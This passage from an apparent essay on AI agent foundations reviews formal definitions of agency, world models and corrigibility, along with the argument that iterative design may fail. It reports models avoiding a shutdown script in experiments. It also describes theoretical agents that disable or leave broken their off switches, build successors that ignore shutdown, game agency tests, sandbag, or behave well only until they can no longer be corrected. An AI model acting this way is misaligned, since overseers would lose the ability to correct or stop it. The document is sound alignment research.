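Suppose the statements are "the 10th digit of pi is a 7", "the 100th digit is a 7", "the 1,000th digit is a 7" and so on. A tenth of them are true, and no efficient program can find a pattern. If prices stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell shares for 20 cents each and pay out 10 cents on average. By waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, it could keep its debts bounded while its profits grew without limit. Prices must therefore approach 10 cents to satisfy the criterion.

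Like zero mutual information, the criterion rules out every method of attack in a large class with a single condition. It also passes Wentworth's test of implying properties that it doesn't mention. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that prices satisfying it converge to fixed values, become logically consistent in the limit, and become accurate for many provable statements long before the theorem prover reaches them. They also gave a program that satisfies the criterion.

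One of the theorems shows that a logical inductor can defer to its own later judgement. If it supposes that its future price for a statement will be above 90 cents, its present price, given that supposition, will be roughly 90 cents or more. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the inductor doesn't have to prove that its later judgement is sound.

However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, so they put no useful limit on how wrong the prices can be on any particular day. The program is also far too slow to use. The self-trust covers the inductor's own future beliefs, not a successor with a different design. Even a reliable source of beliefs needs a way to choose actions before it is an agent.

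The five-and-ten problem in *Embedded Agency* shows how hard that last part is. An agent that knows its own source code can take either a $5 or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 gets it $5 and taking the $10 gets it nothing. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If such a proof existed, the agent would take the $5, and "if I take the $10, I get nothing" would be true because the agent never takes the $10. So the statement would be true if it were provable, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

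Making an agent slightly uncertain about its own choice often doesn't help. An agent that almost always goes left might think it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then judge the right-hand path by how well it would do with damaged circuits, so it would keep going left.

### Finding agents by experiment

Developers can't use a theory of ideal agents to determine whether a particular trained system is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes an experimental test. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if they affected the world differently. A rock may block a pipe perfectly, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

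In the main example in "Discovering Agents", a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares and can go left or right. It moves in the direction it chose 75% of the time and slides the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this, the two probabilities swap and the mouse starts going left.

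The method uses the results of many such experiments. Experimenters must be able to change both individual events, such as where the mouse lands, and the mechanisms behind them, such as how slippery the ice is. The algorithm compares experiments that differ in one respect and records what changes in response. To separate goals from means, it also uses experiments that cut a variable off from its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so position is only a means. The algorithm produces a diagram that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither, and groups the decisions and goals by agent.

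Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions. The most demanding are that experimenters can change every mechanism in any way, and that agents respond optimally to every change. They apply the method to worked examples and report no experiments on trained systems.

One example is a content recommendation system. An earlier analysis found that the system would have no incentive to manipulate users if it maximised the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on where the model came from. If developers trained the model on past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the model, and therefore the recommendations. By their definition, the system could then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

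Under this definition, a typical reinforcement learning agent doesn't count as an agent once training is over, because it won't change its behaviour if its actions start to have different effects. Only the agent together with its training process counts. Applied to CoinRun, the test would probably identify the coin as the goal, because retraining with the coin in new places produces an agent that finds it. But developers needed to know that the finished agent was just moving to the right. A language model might do better on this definition, since it can read about a change and adapt without further training.

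Because the test depends on changing the environment, it is less vulnerable to distribution shift than a test that only observes normal behaviour. But training a system against the test could defeat it. If the system learned to recognise the experiments and not respond to them, the test would no more identify it as an agent than it would a rock. This would not contradict the theorem, because the system would violate the assumption that agents respond optimally to every change.

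### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that the result of this test can depend on how the model is drawn. The mouse counts as an agent if the model includes separate variables for mechanisms, but not if it omits them, even though both versions describe the same situation. The paper proposes a score instead of a yes or no. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the function helps predict what the system does.

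The inputs are a system's behaviour, access to its environment, and either a utility function or a range of them to search. For a single decision d in situation s, the predicted probability is proportional to

exp(β × E[U | d, s]),

where β represents competence. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β rises it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The method finds the β that best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the system's choices, minus the same figure for random guessing.

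Take a mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives exactly an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function.

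The researchers tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a goal while wind blows it towards a cliff. They replaced 10% of a policy's moves with random ones, then 50%. Measured against the environment's real reward, the policy scored 2.4 with 10% random moves and 0.2 with 50%. When they used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the same policies, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9. The measure fell as behaviour became more random, but the goal that best explained the behaviour wasn't the one the environment rewarded.

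A second test widened the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score for the real reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. Its score for the fitted utility function stayed between 32 and 36, since the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. With a single goal square, the fitted function scored slightly lower than the real reward. This shows that the search can miss the best explanation, so a low score might mean only that the search failed.

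MacDermott and colleagues didn't train a system against their measure, but the mathematics suggests what would happen. A system that scores exactly zero for some utility function must do no better or worse on that function than random choices would, because otherwise a slightly positive or negative β would predict its behaviour better than chance. So however a mouse is trained, it can't bring its score for cheese down to zero and still get more cheese than it would by choosing randomly.

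The measure covers only the goals that someone tests for. The mouse could score zero for cheese and still go straight for the water. A system can also score near zero for a harmful goal, because the measure reflects how much evidence there is of the goal, regardless of how much harm it could do. Suppose a system makes 1,000 choices between two options, 999 of them at random, and uses the remaining choice to disable its monitoring. Its score for that goal would be 0.69 out of a possible 693.

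A theorem in the paper narrows the first gap. An agent that is goal-directed towards next week's outcome must look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state of the world, as long as its actions affect next week's outcome only through that state. Developers wouldn't have to guess every distant goal, but they would need a full enough description of tomorrow's state and a good way to search for utility functions.

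New environments are a more basic problem, because the measure uses only behaviour in the test environment. In the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "go right" would predict nearly the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. They suggest combining their score with experiments that change the environment, or looking inside the network.

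### Distance from one ideal

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) measures how close a system comes to a particular ideal agent, partly to detect inner optimisers. The ideal agent balances curiosity, which drives it to seek out what it predicts badly, with empowerment, which drives it to keep many options open. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its later state. For example, a robot that can reliably reach any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and one confined to a single room has none.

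The method takes as input a reward function that would produce the system's behaviour. It removes differences between this function and the ideal agent's reward function that don't affect behaviour, such as scale, and then calculates the distance between the two. A smaller distance means more agency. Kapelko reports no experiments and mainly supports the method with a table that matches six common instrumental goals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, to curiosity, empowerment or both.

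The proposal has serious problems. Kapelko says that an agent minimises a weighted sum that includes empowerment, but if empowerment had a positive weight, the agent would avoid having options. Kapelko also claims to have shown that the agency function is convex, which would make it easy to optimise, but argues only that it is smooth. And for a trained network, the reward function that explains its behaviour is usually what developers are trying to find.

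Even a corrected version would be a poor safety test. A system that single-mindedly made paperclips, with no more curiosity than the job required, could be far from the ideal and still dangerous. Training systems to stay far from the ideal might favour such goals. Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

### What robust behaviour requires

Some researchers start from what an agent can do, rather than from a definition, and prove what it must contain. Their theorems use regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result.

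*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. If its regret is zero, the model is exact. A causal model describes the effects of interventions as well as correlations.

Experimenters can infer the agent's model from the points at which it changes its prediction. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether an alarm will sound, and an open valve sets off the alarm with an unknown probability θ. Experimenters open the valve, also force the alarm to sound with probability q, and tell the agent the value of q. The alarm now sounds with probability q + (1 − q) × θ, and an optimal agent switches from "no" to "yes" when this reaches one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, θ must be 0.2. Repeating this with the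 valve closed shows whether the valve affects the alarm.

An agent with small regret might switch slightly early or late. If it can lose up to 0.05 on average, the estimate of θ could range from about 0.16 to 0.24. So an agent's behaviour can reveal an approximate model even if the agent isn't perfect.

The theorem assumes that the shifts include interventions on each relevant variable and mixtures of those interventions, and that the agent can take each shift into account. It also assumes that no single choice is best in every case, because if one were, the agent could ignore its surroundings. The basic version covers only decisions that don't change the variables the reward depends on, as when an agent predicts an alarm.

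*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have a model of how its actions change the world if it has low regret on a wide enough range of goals, including goals that take several steps. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. Experimenters can estimate that probability by asking the agent, for different values of k, whether it would rather aim for the door to open at most k times in the next 100 presses or more than k times. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 30, the probability is about 30%. Longer goals allow more precise estimates, but an agent that is good only at one-step goals needn't have a model at all.

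This proof assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where the agent sees the current state and can reach any state from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

These theorems come closer to Wentworth's standard than the measures do, because they cover every agent that meets the conditions, whatever its design or training. No amount of optimisation can produce an agent that performs this well without the information in the model. The theorems also give some support to his decision to work on world models first. But an agent that deliberately did badly in the experiments would no longer meet the conditions, and its answers would yield a false model or none.

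The claim that an agent "contains a world model" is also weaker than it sounds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can implicitly contain a model. The theorems show that someone could reconstruct the model by asking enough questions. They don't show where the model is inside a network, or that it uses concepts people would recognise, such as "diamond" or "person".

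The method in *General agents contain world models* needs the agent's goal as an input, so it can't reveal what the agent is trying to achieve. Older methods for inferring goals from behaviour need a model of the world instead. Developers can supply the goal when a system reliably does what they ask. If the system has learned a different goal without their knowledge, they would be using the wrong input and could get the wrong world model.

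## Testing formal accounts of accepting correction

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off or having that goal changed. A corrigible agent would accept correction anyway and help to keep it possible. This would be valuable even if nobody could write down human values, because people could fix their mistakes as they found them. Researchers have been trying to define this property mathematically for more than a decade, which makes it a good test of premise 5.

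In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a corrigible system as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and stays correctable as it rewrites itself or builds new systems. They doubt that adding penalties for deception to an ordinary goal would achieve all this, because the agent would still gain from misleading people and would look for ways to do so that the penalties didn't cover.

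To make the problem manageable, they study an agent with a shutdown button and look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

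### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Suppose the agent values normal operation at 10 and shutdown at 2, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Its expected utility is 6, which it could raise to 10 by disabling the button. If the programmers raise the value of shutdown to 15, the agent will have an incentive to get the button pressed, and it might do something alarming so that someone presses it. Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 works only until the utility the agent expects from normal operation changes.

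Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making an AI indifferent to whether people use such a safeguard. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility after taking action a is

- U_N, its normal utility, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), its shutdown utility plus a correction, if somebody does.

The correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

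In the example, f = 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent expects a utility of 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. It would not give up even 0.1 utility to prevent a press. The correction is the same for every way of shutting down, so once somebody presses the button, the agent still does whatever U_S ranks highest.

But the agent wouldn't give up 0.1 in value to keep the button working either. Suppose the button breaks, and repairing it would reduce the value of normal operation to 9.9. The correction would then fall to 7.9, and a press would also be worth 9.9. Leaving the button broken is worth 10, so the agent doesn't repair it.

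The same thing happens with successors. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would lower the agent's utility by 0.1, and that U_S would be −1,000 if they kept running. If the agent leaves out the stop function, the correction rises to 1,010, which cancels the whole penalty. The agent therefore builds machines that ignore the button, however badly U_S rates the result. This problem differs from the Löbian obstacle, which makes it hard for an agent to trust its successors, because this agent has no reason to care whether they obey.

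The formula also fails the third condition. Before anyone presses the button, the agent behaves as if nobody ever will. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, which is worth 5, or first build a small arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever it was unlucky, so that people would shut it down.

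Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. They expect the successor problem to be harder, because it comes from the balancing that makes the agent indifferent. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) prove that utility indifference can work under certain conditions. One condition rules out the successor problem by assumption, since it requires that the agent can still obey a shutdown instruction whatever it did earlier, including through any agents it has built.

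### Treating the button as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The paper proves that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

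Suppose the action is worth +2 or −3 to the human with equal probability. Then

- acting is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5
- switching off is worth 0
- deferring is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, because the human allows the action only if it is good.

Here the robot has a positive reason to keep the switch working, which an indifferent agent lacks. It loses that reason if it is certain of the action's value and thinks the human might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

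The robot needn't be completely certain for this to happen. Say it now gives the good outcome a probability of 90%, so acting at once is worth 1.5. If the human decides wrongly with probability q, deferring is worth

0.9 × 2 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × (−3) × q = 1.8 − 2.1q.

The robot bypasses the human if q is above about 14%. At 99% confidence, the limit falls to about 1.5%. So as a robot learns what people want and becomes more confident, it will tolerate fewer human mistakes. This is sensible if its confidence is justified, but otherwise the robot stops deferring just when people need the switch.

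In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the robot each know things the other doesn't. They find that giving either side more information can make the robot defer either more or less, even when both play as well as possible.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in a robot's programming can make it ignore a human's instruction to shut down. In one example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so nothing the robot learns about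 θ will change its choice, and it has no reason to obey a shutdown instruction.

The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative however the human plays. A wrong prior can have the same effect. If the robot assigns zero probability to the action being harmful, it will interpret every attempt to stop it as a human mistake.

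Carey then tries some repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can get an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot has a way to avoid reaching the state where the instruction works, it takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when nothing is wrong. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button is slightly worse for the robot, but fails if avoiding it brings a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

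The off-switch theorem is still correct, but it assumes the robot has the right reward function and prior. People want an off switch partly in case those are wrong. Carey therefore prefers a system that obeys shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

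Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions of the first theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes that it likes equally.
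- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only what happens as a result.

An agent like this will try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, depending on which expected outcome it prefers. For example, suppose an agent maximises expected utility, with normal operation again worth 10 and shutdown worth 2. If interfering would reduce the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, it would raise the agent's expected utility from 6 to 9.2, so the agent would give up as much as 3.2 units of utility to interfere. An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that more patient agents will give up more.

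Thorstad rejects the sixth assumption for agents that care what people want. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on could be harmful. Thorstad concludes that the theorem shows that catastrophe is likely only if the AI is badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them, and that a separate argument is needed to show that it would be.

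This is a fair objection to using the theorem as evidence that AI will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It is less helpful to someone designing a safeguard, because Carey's robot with the sign error is confused in this way.

### Having no preference

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent would prefer six coins to five in a long trajectory, but would have no preference between any number of coins in a long trajectory and any number in a short one.

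Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If an agent with transitive preferences were indifferent between five coins in a short run and six in a long one, it would have to prefer seven in a long run to five in a short one. It would then have a reason to delay shutdown for the seventh coin. Thornley's agent has no preference in either case, so its preferences are incomplete. It also does not meet the theorem's condition, because it never prefers a longer run to a shorter one.

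Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning to train agents in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The reward encouraged them to choose randomly between short and long runs, and to collect as many coins as they could in whichever length they chose. They learned to do both nearly optimally.

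Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that chooses evenly between them gets about 50 on average, whereas an ordinary agent gets 100. This loss can be arbitrarily large. The agent also delays shutdown half the time. The hope is that it won't spend resources on delaying shutdown, since it doesn't prefer the longer run. But then it presumably has no reason to spend resources on repairing the button either. Thornley's three requirements don't cover repairs or successors, so an agent could satisfy all of them and still share the main weakness of utility indifference.

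### Ranking safety above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate scores. From most to least heavily weighted, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh safety. For example, suppose waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, with a weight of 10, while the task scores between −1 and 1, with a weight of 1. Acting without approval instead of waiting then loses 20 points and can gain at most 2 from the task.

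Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait, tell the truth and leave the switch alone. This holds even if the human is irrational, because the agent gets its points for waiting whatever the human then decides. The theorem therefore shows little more than that an agent which scores highest for waiting will wait. The difficult part is to write, or train, a scoring function that correctly detects waiting, lying and a working switch in every situation a capable agent could create.

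Nayebi accepts that learning accurate scores is the remaining challenge and calls it an ordinary machine learning problem. The abstract describes the errors in the learned scores as mean squared errors, but the theorems assume a limit on the largest error in any possible history, which a low average error doesn't guarantee.

The version for many rounds has another gap, because its assumptions can hold only for agents that discount the future heavily. These agents value a reward one step later at γ times an immediate one. Every safety margin must be greater than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and the four weights together are more than four times the fourth. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, and γ must be below 1/9. Reinforcement learning often uses values above 0.9. Larger weights don't help, because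 they increase both sides of the condition. Judging the safety scores one step at a time, instead of adding them up over the future, might avoid the problem, but somebody would have to train an agent that actually ignored the future when judging safety.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. This limits our ability to check an arbitrary agent, such as one an attacker has modified. Designers can still choose a system they know how to check, and Nayebi shows that checking over a limited number of steps is feasible.

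*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining ideas from all three approaches. With a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of a lower good can make up for the loss of a higher one. Nayebi approximates this effect with large weights.

### Correction as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks the mistake is to give the agent any goal besides accepting correction. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Such a system would fetch coffee only because one of those people wanted it. It would repair its off switch to serve the same objective, so nobody would have to decide how much of another goal it should give up for the repair.

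The proposal assumes that empowering people in this way is a single, simple concept that a system could learn. In *3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility*, Harms (2024) considers it more important to find a natural concept that people can point to than to define it precisely. He attempted a formal measure, but warned in *0. CAST*, the opening post of the same series, that it almost certainly didn't capture what he meant. He later added that the attempt had "failed catastrophically" because it would give an agent an incentive to ruin the universe. If a measure of human power depended on how much difference people's choices made, for example, an agent could raise it by making every wrong choice disastrous.

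In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms concedes that nobody knows the true name of corrigibility, although he thinks careful iteration might still work without it. According to the introduction to Robert Wiblin's October 2025 interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work had tested the idea. Even a corrigible AI would help its overseers do harm as readily as good, so Harms wants a superintelligence to answer only to wise representatives.

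### Why the definitions keep failing

Some of these failures come from conflicting requirements. An agent can't behave exactly like one that cares only about its normal goal and also give up some of that goal to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues noticed this conflict between their fourth and fifth conditions. They also saw that the agent shouldn't preserve the button "at all costs", because it might use vast resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Somebody has to decide how much of its normal goal the agent should give up to keep the button working, because the intuitive idea of corrigibility doesn't specify how much.

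It doesn't fully define shutdown either. If the agent on the building site stops every machine at once, it might endanger people nearby. If it first dismantles what it has built, part of it must keep running for hours or days. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) claims a design that meets all five conditions, but cites a case in which an agent that meets them is less corrigible than people would want. So even a complete solution to the 2015 problem might not make an agent corrigible enough.

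This record supports premise 3, at least for the definitions that researchers have tried. Several did what their designers wanted in the intended case but failed in a simple case they weren't built for. Formal work also had a benefit, because a coin toss and a few lines of algebra exposed flaws that might have been much harder to find in a trained system.

But a series of failures doesn't prove that every definition will fail. Most of these examples concern agents that maximise a fixed utility function, and Soares and colleagues suggest that a solution might have to abandon that framework. Nayebi's impossibility proof for agents that maximise a single reward assumes that tampering with the reward yields more than twice as much as any honest action and that catastrophes yield positive reward. An agent with those incentives would be dangerous under any theory. Nayebi's own design also adds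 its five scores into one number, so the proof can't rule out every design that uses a single reward.

The failures do count against the claim in premise 5 that researchers can find the concepts soon enough. After more than ten years, researchers still have no generally accepted definition of corrigibility, even for toy agents. Few people have worked on the problem, though, so progress might have been slow because of a lack of effort as well as the problem's difficulty.

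### Asking in ordinary language

Anthropic uses English to describe the behaviour it wants from its Claude language models. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, it asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it shouldn't resist correction through lies, sabotage or attempts to escape. Anthropic generally wants Claude to put not undermining oversight above its other values, but to weigh them all in an overall judgement rather than apply a strict ranking.

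A model that understood this request would handle many of the cases that defeated the formulas. It would see that it shouldn't leave an off switch broken to save a trivial cost or build machines that ignore the switch, and that checking the switch a million times was absurd. Nobody would have to work out in advance how to weigh a working switch against other goals. But no theorem guarantees that training will produce a model that understands the request this way and acts on it.

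Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) that shows how much a prompt's wording can affect whether models resist shutdown. They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction to allow shutdown in the prompt, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A much stronger instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a separate study, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

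This suggests much of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions, and plain language can fix much of it. But these were 2025 models with little at stake, and an instruction in a prompt isn't the same as a lasting disposition. In the experiment with synthetic documents, a model gave all the right answers about cheating and still became more misaligned after further training. A model's ability to explain corrigibility well is similarly weak evidence that it will stay corrigible.

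Harms's argument also applies to the constitution. A model with values besides corrigibility has reasons to resist changes to them, and as it becomes more capable those reasons might outweigh its respect for oversight. But those values could also lead it to refuse when its overseers ask for something terrible, which a purely corrigible system wouldn't do. Anthropic accepts some risk that the model will resist correction in order to reduce the risk that it will obey terrible requests, and Harms does the opposite.

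Both approaches need an account of what counts as manipulation. Rewarding true statements, as Nayebi does, doesn't provide one, because carefully selected true statements can also manipulate people. We usually distinguish helping someone decide from deciding for them, which assumes that the person has a will that others can respect or override. A system with a detailed model of the brain might find only that everything it says changes what the listener will later want. It would then face the same problem as the diamond-making AI, because its goal would refer to something its new model doesn't contain.

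## Whether trial and error can replace theory

If Claude misreads a passage of its constitution, Anthropic can find the misreading, change the wording or the training, and check whether the next model does better. Most engineering works this way. If trial and error also works for a superintelligence, nobody needs a formal definition of corrigibility first, though one might still be useful. Premise 4 is that it won't work, because failures won't show early or clearly enough for people to repair them.

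In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues that anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should mostly prepare for cases where iterative design can't handle alignment. He agrees that people are good at iterative design, and he thinks we will probably survive if it can handle alignment. His argument doesn't show that iterative design is likely to fail, and someone who gave it a 95% chance of success could still accept the argument.

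### Four steps that can fail

In iterative design, developers try a design, notice what goes wrong, diagnose the cause, change the design and try again. Wentworth's reasons for expecting this process to fail apply to different steps.

A sudden gain in capability could leave developers with only one try. If a system became far more capable in the middle of training, as in Soares's sharp left turn, the first version at the new level might already be impossible to switch off. Even if its failures were obvious, people could no longer correct them.

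Several of the other reasons make problems hard to notice. A system that has learned a goal of its own, and understands that its developers would remove the goal, has a reason to behave well until they can no longer remove it. In tests it would look just like an aligned system.

Problems can also become hidden without any such plan. Wentworth imagines a software executive who is worried about errors and pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently. Suppose it has 100 faults, 80 of which produce messages. The developers repair 50 of those and remove the messages for the other 30. The software still has 50 faults, but the dashboard shows none, so the executive has no reason to look for them.

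Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback does the same to AI, removing the faults that people notice but also favouring any behaviour whose faults they systematically overlook. Selection alone is enough to cause this, so it can happen even with weak systems. He therefore calls the method "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes. More generally, he expects a company to see warning signs and train until they disappear, without finding the cause.

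Companies already give their staff reasons to hide problems, and Wentworth argues that these problems often do stay hidden until there is a disaster. In his view, humanity has survived this because 20th-century technology wasn't powerful enough to kill everyone.

His executive could fix this fairly easily, though, by asking the customers. Iterative design can still work when faults are hidden if somebody keeps a source of information whose results the developers aren't rewarded for improving. For AI, this could be a set of tests that nobody trains on. Using those tests to choose between finished models also applies some optimisation pressure, but choosing the best of eight models applies only 3 bits. This remedy works less well against a system that deliberately behaves well in every test.

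Tests also can't reveal a problem that nobody thinks to test for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and the plans soon spread widely. The design could easily be turned into a bomb, but the AI never mentioned this because nobody asked.

Leaded petrol illustrates slow feedback. It made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people's brains became clear only after decades of widespread use. No short laboratory test would have revealed it. But lead was already a known poison, and doctors such as Alice Hamilton warned against the fuel in the 1920s. So the example is partly about people ignoring a warning, which a better theory might not have prevented. Governments eventually banned the fuel, after enormous damage. Slow feedback rules out iterative design only if the damage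 is irreversible by the time people understand it.

Even when people know something might be wrong, they may be unable to diagnose it. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI adviser says the powder will explode, and another says making it is a ritual that lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, and hearing them debate wouldn't help him much. He could test the powder, but only by following a procedure he doesn't understand and setting off explosives at home. Choosing better advisers would also be hard, because he would need some expertise to recognise an expert.

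The last reason, which Wentworth takes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, affects the choice of what to change. Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try different messages and keep the ones that work, because it soon finds out whether he is persuaded. But if it wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, it gets no such quick feedback. It might measure how confident he feels, but trial and error would then find messages that make him confident, whether or not he decides well.

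Wentworth considers this the most fundamental reason, because engineers in other fields usually know what they want, while alignment researchers still have to find out. It applies more to human values than to corrigibility, because people can tell straight away whether a system shut down when asked, even if they can't tell why it did.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave a stronger version of the argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He says developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He grants that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, but if this first try fails, nobody will be alive to learn from the mistake.

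He expects that people could learn how to align AI within about a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he worries that developers will have only one critical try and little time to prepare for it. He expects that two years after the first developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be too.

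*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares the problem to choosing a dictator. To test whether a colleague would abuse power, you could make him the mock dictator of your town. But he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out, so his good behaviour wouldn't tell you much about what he would do with an army.

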